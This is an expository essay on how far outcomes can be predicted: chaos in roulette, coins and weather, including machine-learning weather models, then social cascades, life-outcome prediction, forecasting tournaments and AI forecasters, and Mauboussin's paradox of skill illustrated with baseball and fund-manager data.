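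Using hand-timed measurements, Small and Tse predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, a return of 18%. This is weak evidence, because random guesses would do at least as well about 22% of the time (Small and Tse give a probability below 15%) and the return has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. They also recorded 700 spins with a camera mounted above the wheel. The ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than expected by chance, but most pockets showed no clear departure from chance. Small and Tse conclude that prediction is possible but the profit margin is slim, and that a casino could remove it with small adjustments to the wheel. A casino could also stop taking bets before the spin, so that players would have to guess.

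A coin toss also obeys simple physics. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out that a coin flipped by a person wobbles, so it spends slightly more time in the air with its original side up. They predicted that it would land on that side about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) tested this with 48 people and 350,757 flips in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. The coins landed heads 50.0% of the time, but they landed on their starting side 50.8% of the time, about nine standard deviations above an even split.

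The same toss therefore has different odds for different observers. Someone who sees which side starts up can expect to win about $15 over 1,000 even bets of $1 by betting on that side, though bad luck would still leave them behind about 31% of the time. Someone who does not see the starting side has no edge. Knowing who is flipping also helps, since individual rates ranged from 49% to 60%, and the bias tended to shrink with practice. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a robot watching the toss with a high-speed camera could predict the result.

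A skilled observer has nothing comparable to measure in a well-shuffled deck. If nobody saw the cards during the shuffle, the top card has a 4 in 52 chance of being an ace, for beginners and experts alike. Skill helps only once cards appear. If the first 20 cards include no aces, a player who kept count will know that the chance for the next card has risen to 4 in 32. A roulette ball is easier to predict because its speed is visible, even though the ball is still moving when the betting starts and the order of the deck is already settled.

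### When errors double

While the roulette ball is on the track, prediction errors stay roughly in proportion to measurement errors. In a chaotic system they grow exponentially instead:

error after time t = initial error × 2^(t / doubling time)

Cutting the initial error to a tenth keeps a forecast useful for log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more doubling times. The last column of the table assumes that errors double every day and a half.

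| Improvement in measurement | Extra doubling times | Extra days of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 30 |

Pinball is harder to predict because uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, according to the blog post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. An initial uncertainty the width of an atom would exceed two centimetres after 12 bounces. Measuring the position ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by fewer than two bounces.

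More computing power reduces only the error that comes from calculation. Even a perfect calculation goes wrong if its starting point is imprecise. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) note that weather forecasts seem to have improved linearly. They guess that exponential growth in computing power has been offset because forecasting gets exponentially harder with each extra day ahead.

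### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurement cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although the table implies that it could. Errors in small features such as eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the large systems. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time to the forecast than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all the improvements together could never add more than eight days.

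The usual estimate of the limit on useful weather forecasts is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later acknowledged that his own model left out important processes, but more realistic models have changed the estimate only modestly. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that reducing initial errors to a tenth of their current size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other simulations put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

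Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from records of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with what happened, and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, first for short forecasts and then for longer ones. The error at ten days fell by an average of 86%. In a set of 61 forecasts that they adjusted over 32 days, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

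Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to choose the starting conditions, so these were not real forecasts. Hindsight may explain much of the success, as in a backtest of a trading rule. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast rather than correcting errors in the measurements. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

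Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the challenge further. They left the starting conditions unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the later weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. The improvement from adjusting the starting conditions is therefore poor evidence that they caused the error.

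Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both models. GraphCast's improvement fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Most of GraphCast's original gain was apparently specific to that model. They now say they are less certain that their earlier result points to a longer limit.

Tobias Selz and George Craig found a different problem in 2023. Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors seen in physics-based models, and Vonich and Hakim found the same in GraphCast. A model without this growth can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just weather simulated by the model, so small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. But they used the real weather to choose the starting conditions,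 which weakens this reply.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm Selz and Craig's finding and suggest a cause. AI weather models learn from data that leave out small, fast processes, so they can learn the average effect of those processes without the errors that come with them. The team tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained on every variable at short intervals reproduced something like the rapid error growth, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of models trained on the slow variables at longer intervals.

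Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, and its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. The shorter steps may also reduce accuracy because the model can add its own errors 24 times a day instead of once.

None of this is good evidence that real forecasts of day-to-day weather can be skillful beyond two weeks. But scientists have before now badly misjudged what is possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, and current AI models need about 40 years.

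The limit also depends on what one predicts. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon six weeks from now, but slow changes in the atmosphere remain partly predictable. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained an AI model to forecast only these slow changes. It outperformed the leading physics-based system on several measures for weeks five and six.

### Acting without a forecast

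Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would limit even a superintelligence, which they define as a system with as much intelligence, memory and computing power as one likes, but still subject to the laws of physics. Such a system could have little advantage over humans at tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do them well. They count long-range prediction of chaotic systems among the hard tasks. They accept that a superintelligence could still predict averages and find patterns that humans have missed, but conclude that without better predictions to plan on, "intelligence becomes much less useful".

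Critics accept most of the essay's claims about prediction but reject that conclusion. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same argument would imply that humans can achieve little, since they also live among chaotic systems, yet they achieve a great deal. To show that extra intelligence would add little, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world.

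Pinball itself is a counterexample, because professional players rarely need to know where the ball would go after a dozen bounces. They catch it with the flippers and send it up ramps that bring it back. One reviewer of the pinball post repeats a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days. Commenters add that fast control can make up for poor prediction, as in fusion reactors, where simple but very quick systems hold a chaotic plasma in place.

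The doubling formula explains why this works. Suppose that an object's position error starts at 1 millimetre and doubles every second. Someone who measures and corrects the position every second keeps the error within about 2 millimetres, whereas after ten seconds without correction it would be about a metre. Frequent small corrections therefore limit the error more than any practical improvement in the first measurement could.

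Steering also has limits. In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong version of the essay, one participant points out that control of a chaotic system lasts only as long as the interventions continue. Another adds that opponents who react quickly can cancel a small push. The rules of many contests also forbid steering. For example, roulette players may not touch the ball and poker players may not rearrange the deck.

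People can hedge against events they can neither predict nor control. A farmer who can't predict the summer might choose between a crop that earns 10 in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and another that earns the reverse. Planting half of each earns 6 whatever the weather. This removes the luck from the result, but a farmer with a perfect forecast would earn 10 every year, so not knowing the weather still costs the hedging farmer 4.

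Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which might make people harder to manipulate. They admit that it is largely an open question how much chaos affects the brain as a whole. But manipulation may not require precise predictions. In the British persuasion experiments, the AI shifted opinions without needing to predict what each person would say.

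## How far human events can be forecast

A record company releases a song only once, so if the song becomes a hit, nobody can observe whether the same audience would have chosen it again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several artificial markets side by side.

Their 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while participants in each world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice,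 once with the songs placed at random in a grid and once with them listed by number of downloads.

The choices of the independent group served as a measure of each song's quality. In all eight worlds of each experiment, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger when the list put popular songs first. The best songs rarely flopped and the worst rarely became hits, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

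Early downloads attract later ones, so a small chance lead can grow into a large one. Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that no amount of skill or information could fully predict the outcome in one world. This holds for a forecaster who knows only the songs and the audience's general tastes. A forecaster who knew each visitor's taste and order of arrival could in principle do better, but no record company has that information.

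The researchers expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where critics and advertising also steer people, but companies control some of that influence. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the songs' popularity figures and showed the false figures to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, so a company may be able to create a hit even if it cannot predict one.

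### How far posts spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how often people on Twitter would repost a link. They measured success by R², the share of the variance in results that a prediction accounts for. A model with complete information about the lasting qualities of a post and its author would have an R² equal to the share of variance due to skill.

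They used 852 million posts from February 2015, trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last.

| What the model knew | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's content and past success | Under 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| The same, plus the user's past success | 0.42 |
| The same, for posts with complete data only | 0.48 |

Predictions based on the user's past success alone were almost as accurate as those based on all the information together. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variance is random. That is plausible, but their models described a link mainly by its website, its subject category and the words in its title. A model that analyzed the content of the article or video might estimate its appeal better.

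To find out how well a perfect model could predict the size of a cascade, researchers simulated a network of 7 million users in which each person who shares a post passes it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They ran 8 billion cascades and calculated how much the sizes varied when the starting user and the contagiousness of the post were the same. If all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge would reach an R² of 0.93. If contagiousness varied by 15% between posts, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew the exact value for each post. This is probably because the more contagious posts sometimes spread very far, and the sizes of these large cascades vary the most.

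Small errors in estimating how contagious a post is also make forecasts less accurate. In one set of simulations, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error rose from 20% to 30%.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably close to what their models achieved. The simulations show how low the limit can be, but they don't establish it for Twitter, because the network is simplified and the result depends heavily on how much posts differ. R² also squares the errors, so a few enormous cascades strongly affect the score. A model could separate popular from unpopular posts well and still have a low R².

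A forecaster who has seen a post's first reposts can predict its final reach much better than one who must predict it before the post is published. Martin and colleagues exclude forecasts based on early reposts because such forecasts are little use to someone deciding what to write.

### Predicting children's lives

Social influence is less of an obstacle to predicting one child's school grades, and researchers often blame poor predictions of this kind on a lack of data. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much rich data would help. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used a long-running American survey to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The teams had 12,942 variables from the child's birth to age 9. The organisers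 gave them the outcomes for 2,121 families and withheld those for 1,591 others for the final test.

The best prediction of grades had an R² of 0.19, so its typical error was only 10% smaller than that from predicting the average for everyone. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict, and the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the error depended mostly on the family and little on the technique.

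Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the error of such predictions into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people who look identical in the data. If two children gave the same answers to every question but one later had much better grades, no method could predict both correctly. Learning error comes from having too few people in the data to estimate the true average for each kind of person.

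The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out what was missing from the data. They chose many whose children's grades had been far from the best model's prediction. The table gives three examples on a scale from 1 to 4 (the names are pseudonyms).

| Child | Predicted grades | Actual grades | What the data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | He attended online school from the basement that term and often played video games |
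| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour and relatives gave her a great deal of support |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest option, "not very close" |

Only one of these three causes, Charles's move to the basement, happened after the survey at age 9. A better survey could have recorded the other two, Lola's relatives and Hennessey's troubles at home. So the irreducible error in Lundberg and colleagues' formula includes a good deal of error that other information could reduce.

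These explanations also rely on hindsight. The family knew the child's grades, although the main interviewer did not, and most families can name a reason for a bad year. Other children may have had similar problems and done well anyway.

Collecting more data helps only to a limited extent. Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More questions per family would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error, because a model could fit more possible patterns. Even with only 1,000 variables, a simple model that allows each pair to interact has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the teams had data on only 2,121 families. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions from surveys like this one to usually have low accuracy, except over very short periods or for outcomes that closely follow their own past values.

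In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling any of this unpredictable, because nobody knows what researchers will be able to measure in future. They point to early work with government records and children's essays that seems to predict more accurately. They are right that a low score today cannot prove that accuracy will always be low. For example, *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of 0.013 for age at death, but the models used only basic social and demographic facts, and a doctor with medical records would presumably do better. Still, even a perfect record of Charles's first nine years would not have included the term he later spent in the basement.

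### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting tournaments set questions about future events and ask for probabilities. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe.

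Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day scores 0.25 in a town where it rains on half of all days, but 0.09 in a town where it rains on one day in ten.

Forecasters can improve their scores by reducing bias, reducing noise or gaining information, and Satopää and colleagues (2021) proposed a model that separates the three. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is scatter that has nothing to do with the outcome, as when the same person answers the same question differently in the morning and the afternoon. Information is whatever makes a forecaster's probabilities higher for events that happen than for those that don't.

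A simplified example shows how each affects the Brier score. Suppose half the events in a tournament happen, and a forecaster can sort the questions into two equal groups, one in which 70% of the events happen and one in which 30% do.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Has no information and always says 50% | 0.25 |
| Sorts the questions and says 70% or 30% | 0.21 |
| Does the same but is always 10 points too high | 0.22 |
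| Does the same but is 10 points too high or too low at random | 0.22 |
| Has better information and can correctly say 90% or 10% | 0.09 |

Removing the bias or noise improves the score by only 0.01. Any further gain has to come from more information, and irreducible error limits how much can be found.

Averaging several people's forecasts is a simple way to reduce noise. If four forecasters make independent random errors of 10 percentage points, averaging their answers cuts the mean squared error due to noise from 0.01 to 0.0025. Averaging does not reduce a bias that they all share.

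### How many questions a tournament needs

Small differences in Brier scores can reflect real differences in skill, but luck can easily hide them. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how long it takes for skill to show. Suppose every event in a tournament has a 50% chance of happening, and one entrant always forecasts 50% while another always forecasts 60%. The second entrant's expected score is 0.01 worse, but they win if more than 55% of the events happen, which has a probability of about 16% over 100 questions and 2% over 400.

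Most tournaments have many more than two entrants. If 100 people each made errors of 10 points, in independent directions, the chance that at least one of them would beat the perfect forecaster over 400 questions would be roughly 90%. The winner of a large tournament is therefore quite likely to be a good forecaster who was also lucky.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also compares two forecasters directly. If their probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, the standard deviation due to luck in the difference between their average scores over 100 questions is at most 0.01. A gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence that one is better.

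MacKay won a tournament of this kind among colleagues at the University of York during the 2010 football World Cup. Lower scores were better, and for matches with three possible results, a forecast that all three were equally likely scored 0.333. MacKay scored 0.298 over the 64 matches and won by 0.002, ahead of a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' probabilities. He concludes that he was probably lucky.

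A prize for first place alone makes the results even less informative. With a few questions left, an entrant in second place has a reason to forecast 100% for an event they think is 55% likely. MacKay moved his last forecasts closer to the bookmakers' odds to protect his lead.

### AI forecasters

AI systems probably caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026, sooner than some had expected. In February Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its benchmark of continually renewed questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means statistically indistinguishable performance. Its author works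 with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for about $2,000. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

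ForecastBench results suggest that the margin between AI and the best humans was too small to detect in mid-2026. The cup does little to change that estimate, since finishing first does not show how large the lead was, and with hundreds of forecasters taking part, luck may have helped decide the winner. Luck could also explain why three AIs finished in the top five, because systems built on similar language models probably make similar forecasts and so tend to be lucky on the same questions. The human entrants also may not have been the world's best.

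Equal scores could mean that humans and AI are both close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance, or that AI is passing the human level on its way to much better forecasts, as chess engines passed human players and kept improving. Some signs suggest that forecasts can still improve. Telling the Future points out that AI systems cannot open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes make mistakes with probability. These faults are probably fixable. The systems also gather information faster than any person can. Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

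Some people forecast better than others, which also shows that ordinary forecasts can be improved. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting tournaments. Looking 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell apart events that would happen and events that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. If AI keeps improving at other tasks while its forecasting scores stay level with those of superforecasters, that will be better evidence of a limit on forecasting than the results so far.

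Profits on prediction markets are a more dramatic but less reliable sign of skill. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, almost sixteen doublings. A trader with no skill who staked everything on sixteen even bets in a row would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of winning them all. Few people bet so recklessly, and the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so skill probably played a part. But people hear about this trader because he won. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, has made a more ordinary 6% since June on an initial $100,000.

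AI forecasters may be weaker on the questions that matter most for decisions. A government wants to know how a policy would change the crime rate, not just whether crime will rise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to its author thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The Metaculus Cup covers only about four months, and a forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people are still better at predicting several years ahead. Competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

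## Why luck decides more as competitors get better

When the best forecasters are almost equally good, luck largely decides which of them wins a tournament, even if all of them are better than any earlier winner. Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he explains that competitors usually become more alike in skill as they improve, so luck accounts for more of the difference between their results. A sport can therefore move towards the luck end of his continuum while its players get better.

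Suppose each competitor's result is a skill score plus a luck score, both follow bell curves, and luck always has a standard deviation of 1. If skill has a standard deviation of 2, it accounts for 2² / (2² + 1²), or 80%, of the variance in results. If the standard deviation of skill falls to 0.5, skill accounts for 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or 20%.

| Standard deviation of skill | Skill's share of variance | Chance that the better of two random competitors wins |
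|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 65% |

The calculation does not include average skill. Luck would decide more of the contests in the last row than in the first even if everyone in the last row were far better than everyone in the first.

### The end of .400 hitting

Mauboussin credits the idea to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who used it to explain why .400 batting averages became rare in baseball. A batting average is a player's hits divided by official times at bat, so a .400 hitter gets a hit four times in ten. Between 1901 and 1930, the best hitter in the major leagues reached .400 in nine of the thirty seasons. Since then, only Ted Williams has done it in the American or National League, in 1941. Official records now also include the Negro Leagues, and Blum (2024) reports in *Josh Gibson becomes MLB career and season batting leader* that Gibson's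 .466 in 1943 is the new season record. According to The Analyst (2024), only Williams and Gibson have reached .400 since 1941.

The league batting average was .259 from 1876 to 1890, when players hit .400 twelve times, and .259 again in the 1980s, when nobody did, according to figures compiled in *Minimum Quality Standards in Baseball* (Miceli, 2005). The disappearance of .400 hitters therefore wasn't simply due to pitchers and fielders gaining an advantage, which should have lowered everyone's average. The leagues helped keep the average stable by adjusting the strike zone and the height of the pitcher's mound.

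In *Losing the Edge*, Gould compared the five best and five worst regular hitters of each year with the league batting average. In the nineteenth century, the best were 91 points above it (a point is .001). The gap was 81 points from 1901 to 1930 and 69 after that. The worst hitters also moved closer to the average, from 71 points below it in the earliest years to about 35 in the mid-twentieth century. Gould's explanation is that fielders learned where to stand and teams studied each hitter's weaknesses, so great hitters had fewer mistakes to exploit. He expected both gaps to widen again when the leagues added teams in the 1960s, but only the gap for the worst hitters widened, in the 1970s.

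A Baseball Prospectus article extends the data to 2006 and shows that the spread of batting averages kept shrinking. A .400 average was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the 1920s and 3.98 in the 1990s. If averages followed a bell curve, about one hitter in 290 would reach .400 in the 1920s and one in 29,000 in the 1990s.

Miceli shows that the best batting averages can fall even if the best players are as good as ever. In his model, a player's batting average depends on his ability relative to the league's, and better scouting keeps weak players out. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 30 to 100 and a player of average ability hits .260. Average ability is then 65, and the best player hits .400. If scouting raises the minimum to 60, average ability rises to 80 and the same player hits only .325, while the league's worst player hits .195 instead of .120.

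The spread could also narrow because players became equally mediocre, so a narrower spread does not prove that play improved. Baseball Prospectus offers separate evidence from pitchers' batting. Teams choose pitchers for their pitching, so pitchers' batting skill should stay roughly constant, but they have hit steadily worse relative to other players since 1871. The most likely reason is that the other players got better. The decline slowed after the Second World War, so most of the improvement may have come early.

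### How much of the convergence is real

The spread of batting averages includes luck. Bill James Online's *On Babe Ruth* notes that among 50 equally skilled players, some would hit .300 over a season and others .250. We can use the chance benchmark to remove this luck from the spread. In another article on Bill James Online, the baseball analyst Bill James compares 1954 with 2008, treating everyone who played a given position for a team as one hitter. Each of these combined hitters had about 600 at-bats. If the at-bats were independent, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 18 points of batting average.

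| | 1954 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of batting averages | 29 points | 24 points |
| Due to luck | 18 points | 18 points |
| Due to skill | 22 points | 16 points |
| Skill's share of variance | 60% | 45% |

This is the paradox in real data, but the result depends on how hitters are grouped. When James groups them by their place in the batting order instead, the same calculation gives a fall from 51% to 45%. He concludes that players have continued to converge but that "the differences are not huge".

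Teams have also become closer in skill. Palmer estimates that the standard deviation of team skill fell from about 13 wins in 1901–1950 to about 9 since 1971, which lowers skill's share of the variance in full-season wins from roughly 81% to 67%. Rules that spread talent more evenly may explain some of the change.

The pitching Triple Crown fits the theory less well than the batting one. A hitter wins the Triple Crown by leading the league in batting average, home runs and runs batted in. Andres, in *Can Stephen Jay Gould's theory explain why there were no batting Triple Crowns*, counts nine winners in the 34 seasons before 1967 and only one after that year. But pitchers won theirs seven times in those 34 seasons and have won it ten times since. Andres suggests that the pitching award depends more on teammates, which is possible but which he doesn't test.

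Yan, Burgos and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing baseball players across eras via novel Full House Modeling*, rate players by how far they stood above their rivals and by how many people could have competed for their places. The best of 1,000 people drawn from a bell curve is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 is 4.4 above, so leading a league that draws on more people implies more talent. The ratings put Barry Bonds and Willie Mays ahead of Babe Ruth, though Ruth and Ty Cobb were so far ahead of their contemporaries that they stay near the top. The ratings depend heavily on the estimated number of potential players and assume that the most talented people played in the major leagues.

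### Better fund managers with the same returns

Mauboussin also sees skill converging among investors. In *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015) studied 3,126 American share funds from 1979 to 2011 and found rising skill but no convergence. Because returns fall as funds put more money into the same opportunities, they define a fund's skill as the alpha it would earn before fees on its first dollar if no other active funds existed.

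By this measure, average skill rose from 0.24% to 0.42% a month. Actual returns relative to the benchmark showed no upward trend, because active funds also came to own a much larger share of the stock market. Pástor and colleagues estimate that returns in 2011 would have been almost half a percentage point a month higher if the industry had stayed at its 1979 size. The improvement in skill came from new funds. Funds up to three years old beat funds more than ten years old by 0.9% a year before fees.

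The gap between good and bad funds widened. Skill at the 90th percentile rose from 0.98% to 1.23% a month, while skill at the 10th percentile hardly changed. Managers gained nothing from their greater skill because they faced more competition. This mechanism differs from the shrinking spread in baseball. Some of the widening may be luck, since tests of fund skill have trouble distinguishing skill from luck.

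The rise in skill is also an inference. If industry growth lowers returns, but returns stay flat while the industry grows, then skill must have risen to make up the difference. This conclusion is only as reliable as the estimated effect of industry size, which remained when Pástor and colleagues allowed for a general trend over time.

### Choosing among many strong candidates

Luck can also decide who wins when competitors differ widely in skill, provided there are enough of them. In *Success and Luck* (2016), the economist Robert Frank simulated contests in which skill made up 98% of each entrant's score and random luck made up 2%. InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* reports that the most skilled entrant won 22% of contests with 1,000 entrants and only 6% of those with 100,000.

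A large field has many entrants who are nearly as skilled as the best. If skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 20 entrants in a field of 1,000 are within two points of the top, compared with about 2,000 in a field of 100,000. If luck is worth up to two points, one of them is likely to be lucky enough to beat the most skilled entrant and win.

The 2% is luck's weight in the final score, not its share of the variance. If skill and luck scores have the same spread, luck accounts for only 0.04% of the variance in final scores (0.02² divided by 0.02² + 0.98²). Skill can therefore explain almost all of the variance in a field even when the most skilled person usually loses. But if both scores run from 0 to 100, the winner's skill is never more than about two points below the best.

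A simulation in Significance, a statistics magazine, selects 450 professors from 100,000 doctoral students. In the simulation, merit follows a bell curve and luck has a weight of 5%. The professors average 92 out of 100 for merit, compared with 75 for all the students. They average 69 for luck, compared with about 50 for all the students.

### Why the top performers may be less skilled

Frank's winners are still among the most skilled. Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that people with the most extreme results can be less skilled than those just below them. Extreme results come mostly from settings where luck has large effects, such as the artificial music markets, where early success attracted more success.

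A simplified example shows how this can happen. Half of the competitors work in a stable field, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.5, and half work in a volatile one, where it has a standard deviation of 3. Skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both fields. An observer sees each person's result but not which field they work in.

| Result | Chance that the person is in the volatile field | Expected skill |
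|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

A result of 2 implies higher expected skill than a result of 4, because hardly anyone in the stable field gets a 4. Expected skill rises again above 4, but slowly. Within either field alone, a better result always implies higher expected skill. The effect therefore depends on mixing competitors whose results are not equally reliable, as lists of the richest people or the fastest-growing companies do.

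*A normative theory of luck* contrasts this with two older models by James March. In the first, competition has removed the weak, so everyone left is highly skilled and expected merit levels off near the top. In the second, the winners took the greatest risks and were lucky. Neither model predicts that merit falls at the very top. The Swedish earnings data, in which the top 1% scored slightly below the group beneath them, could fit either a plateau or a small fall.

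Later evidence suggests that success may depend least on merit a little below the top. According to *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, Liu and Tsay compared academic papers' citations with researchers' judgements of their impact and found the largest mismatch among moderately successful papers. Early attention could somewhat increase an ordinary paper's citations, but the most cited papers also needed high quality.

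Further rounds of selection may not solve the problem. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show that the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall, even when each result is just skill plus noise.

### When the paradox does not apply

The paradox requires the spread of skill to shrink, which doesn't happen in some fields. Valuentum, an investment newsletter, reports that Mauboussin himself makes an exception for professional basketball, where results became more spread out as skill improved. He attributes this to the wide variation in height among tall players. In business, *How much does performance differ between people?* notes that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, account for more than two thirds of their total market value. But this is a spread of results rather than skill, and self-reinforcing luck could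 account for much of it.

Luck must also shrink more slowly than the differences in skill, if it shrinks at all. If the standard deviation of skill falls from 2 to 0.5 and that of luck falls from 1 to 0.25, skill's share of the variance stays at 80%. Something like this may happen in chess, where stronger players make fewer of the random mistakes that cause upsets, and near-perfect play leads to draws instead of lucky wins.

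The paradox does not apply to an entrant whose skill is far outside the range of the other competitors, even when those competitors have become similar in skill. The next table uses the first example again, with luck's standard deviation fixed at 1, and gives the chance of beating a random member of the field.

| Competitor | Skill's standard deviation is 2 | Skill's standard deviation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
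| Two standard deviations above the field's average skill | 95% | 75% |
| Five units above the field's average skill | 98% | 99.96% |

The competitor in the first row is one of the best in the field and loses much of that advantage when the others catch up. The competitor in the second row nearly always wins in both fields, and wins slightly more often in the closely matched one because that field has no exceptionally strong opponents. About one competitor in 160 is five units above the average in the first field, but practically nobody is in the second. Skill's share is only 20% in the second field because the existing competitors are so similar, but the entrant in the second row would still beat almost all of them.

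## How a small share of variance can carry a large return

Skill can account for less than 1% of the variance in a single contest and still separate good players from bad ones over time. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated skill's share for one turn at bat in baseball, after an argument with a colleague about how much luck matters in sport. He counted a hit as 1 and a failure as 0, and assumed that major-league hitters' true batting averages have a mean of .270 and a standard deviation of .025:

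skill's share = 0.025² / (0.270 × 0.730) = 0.0032

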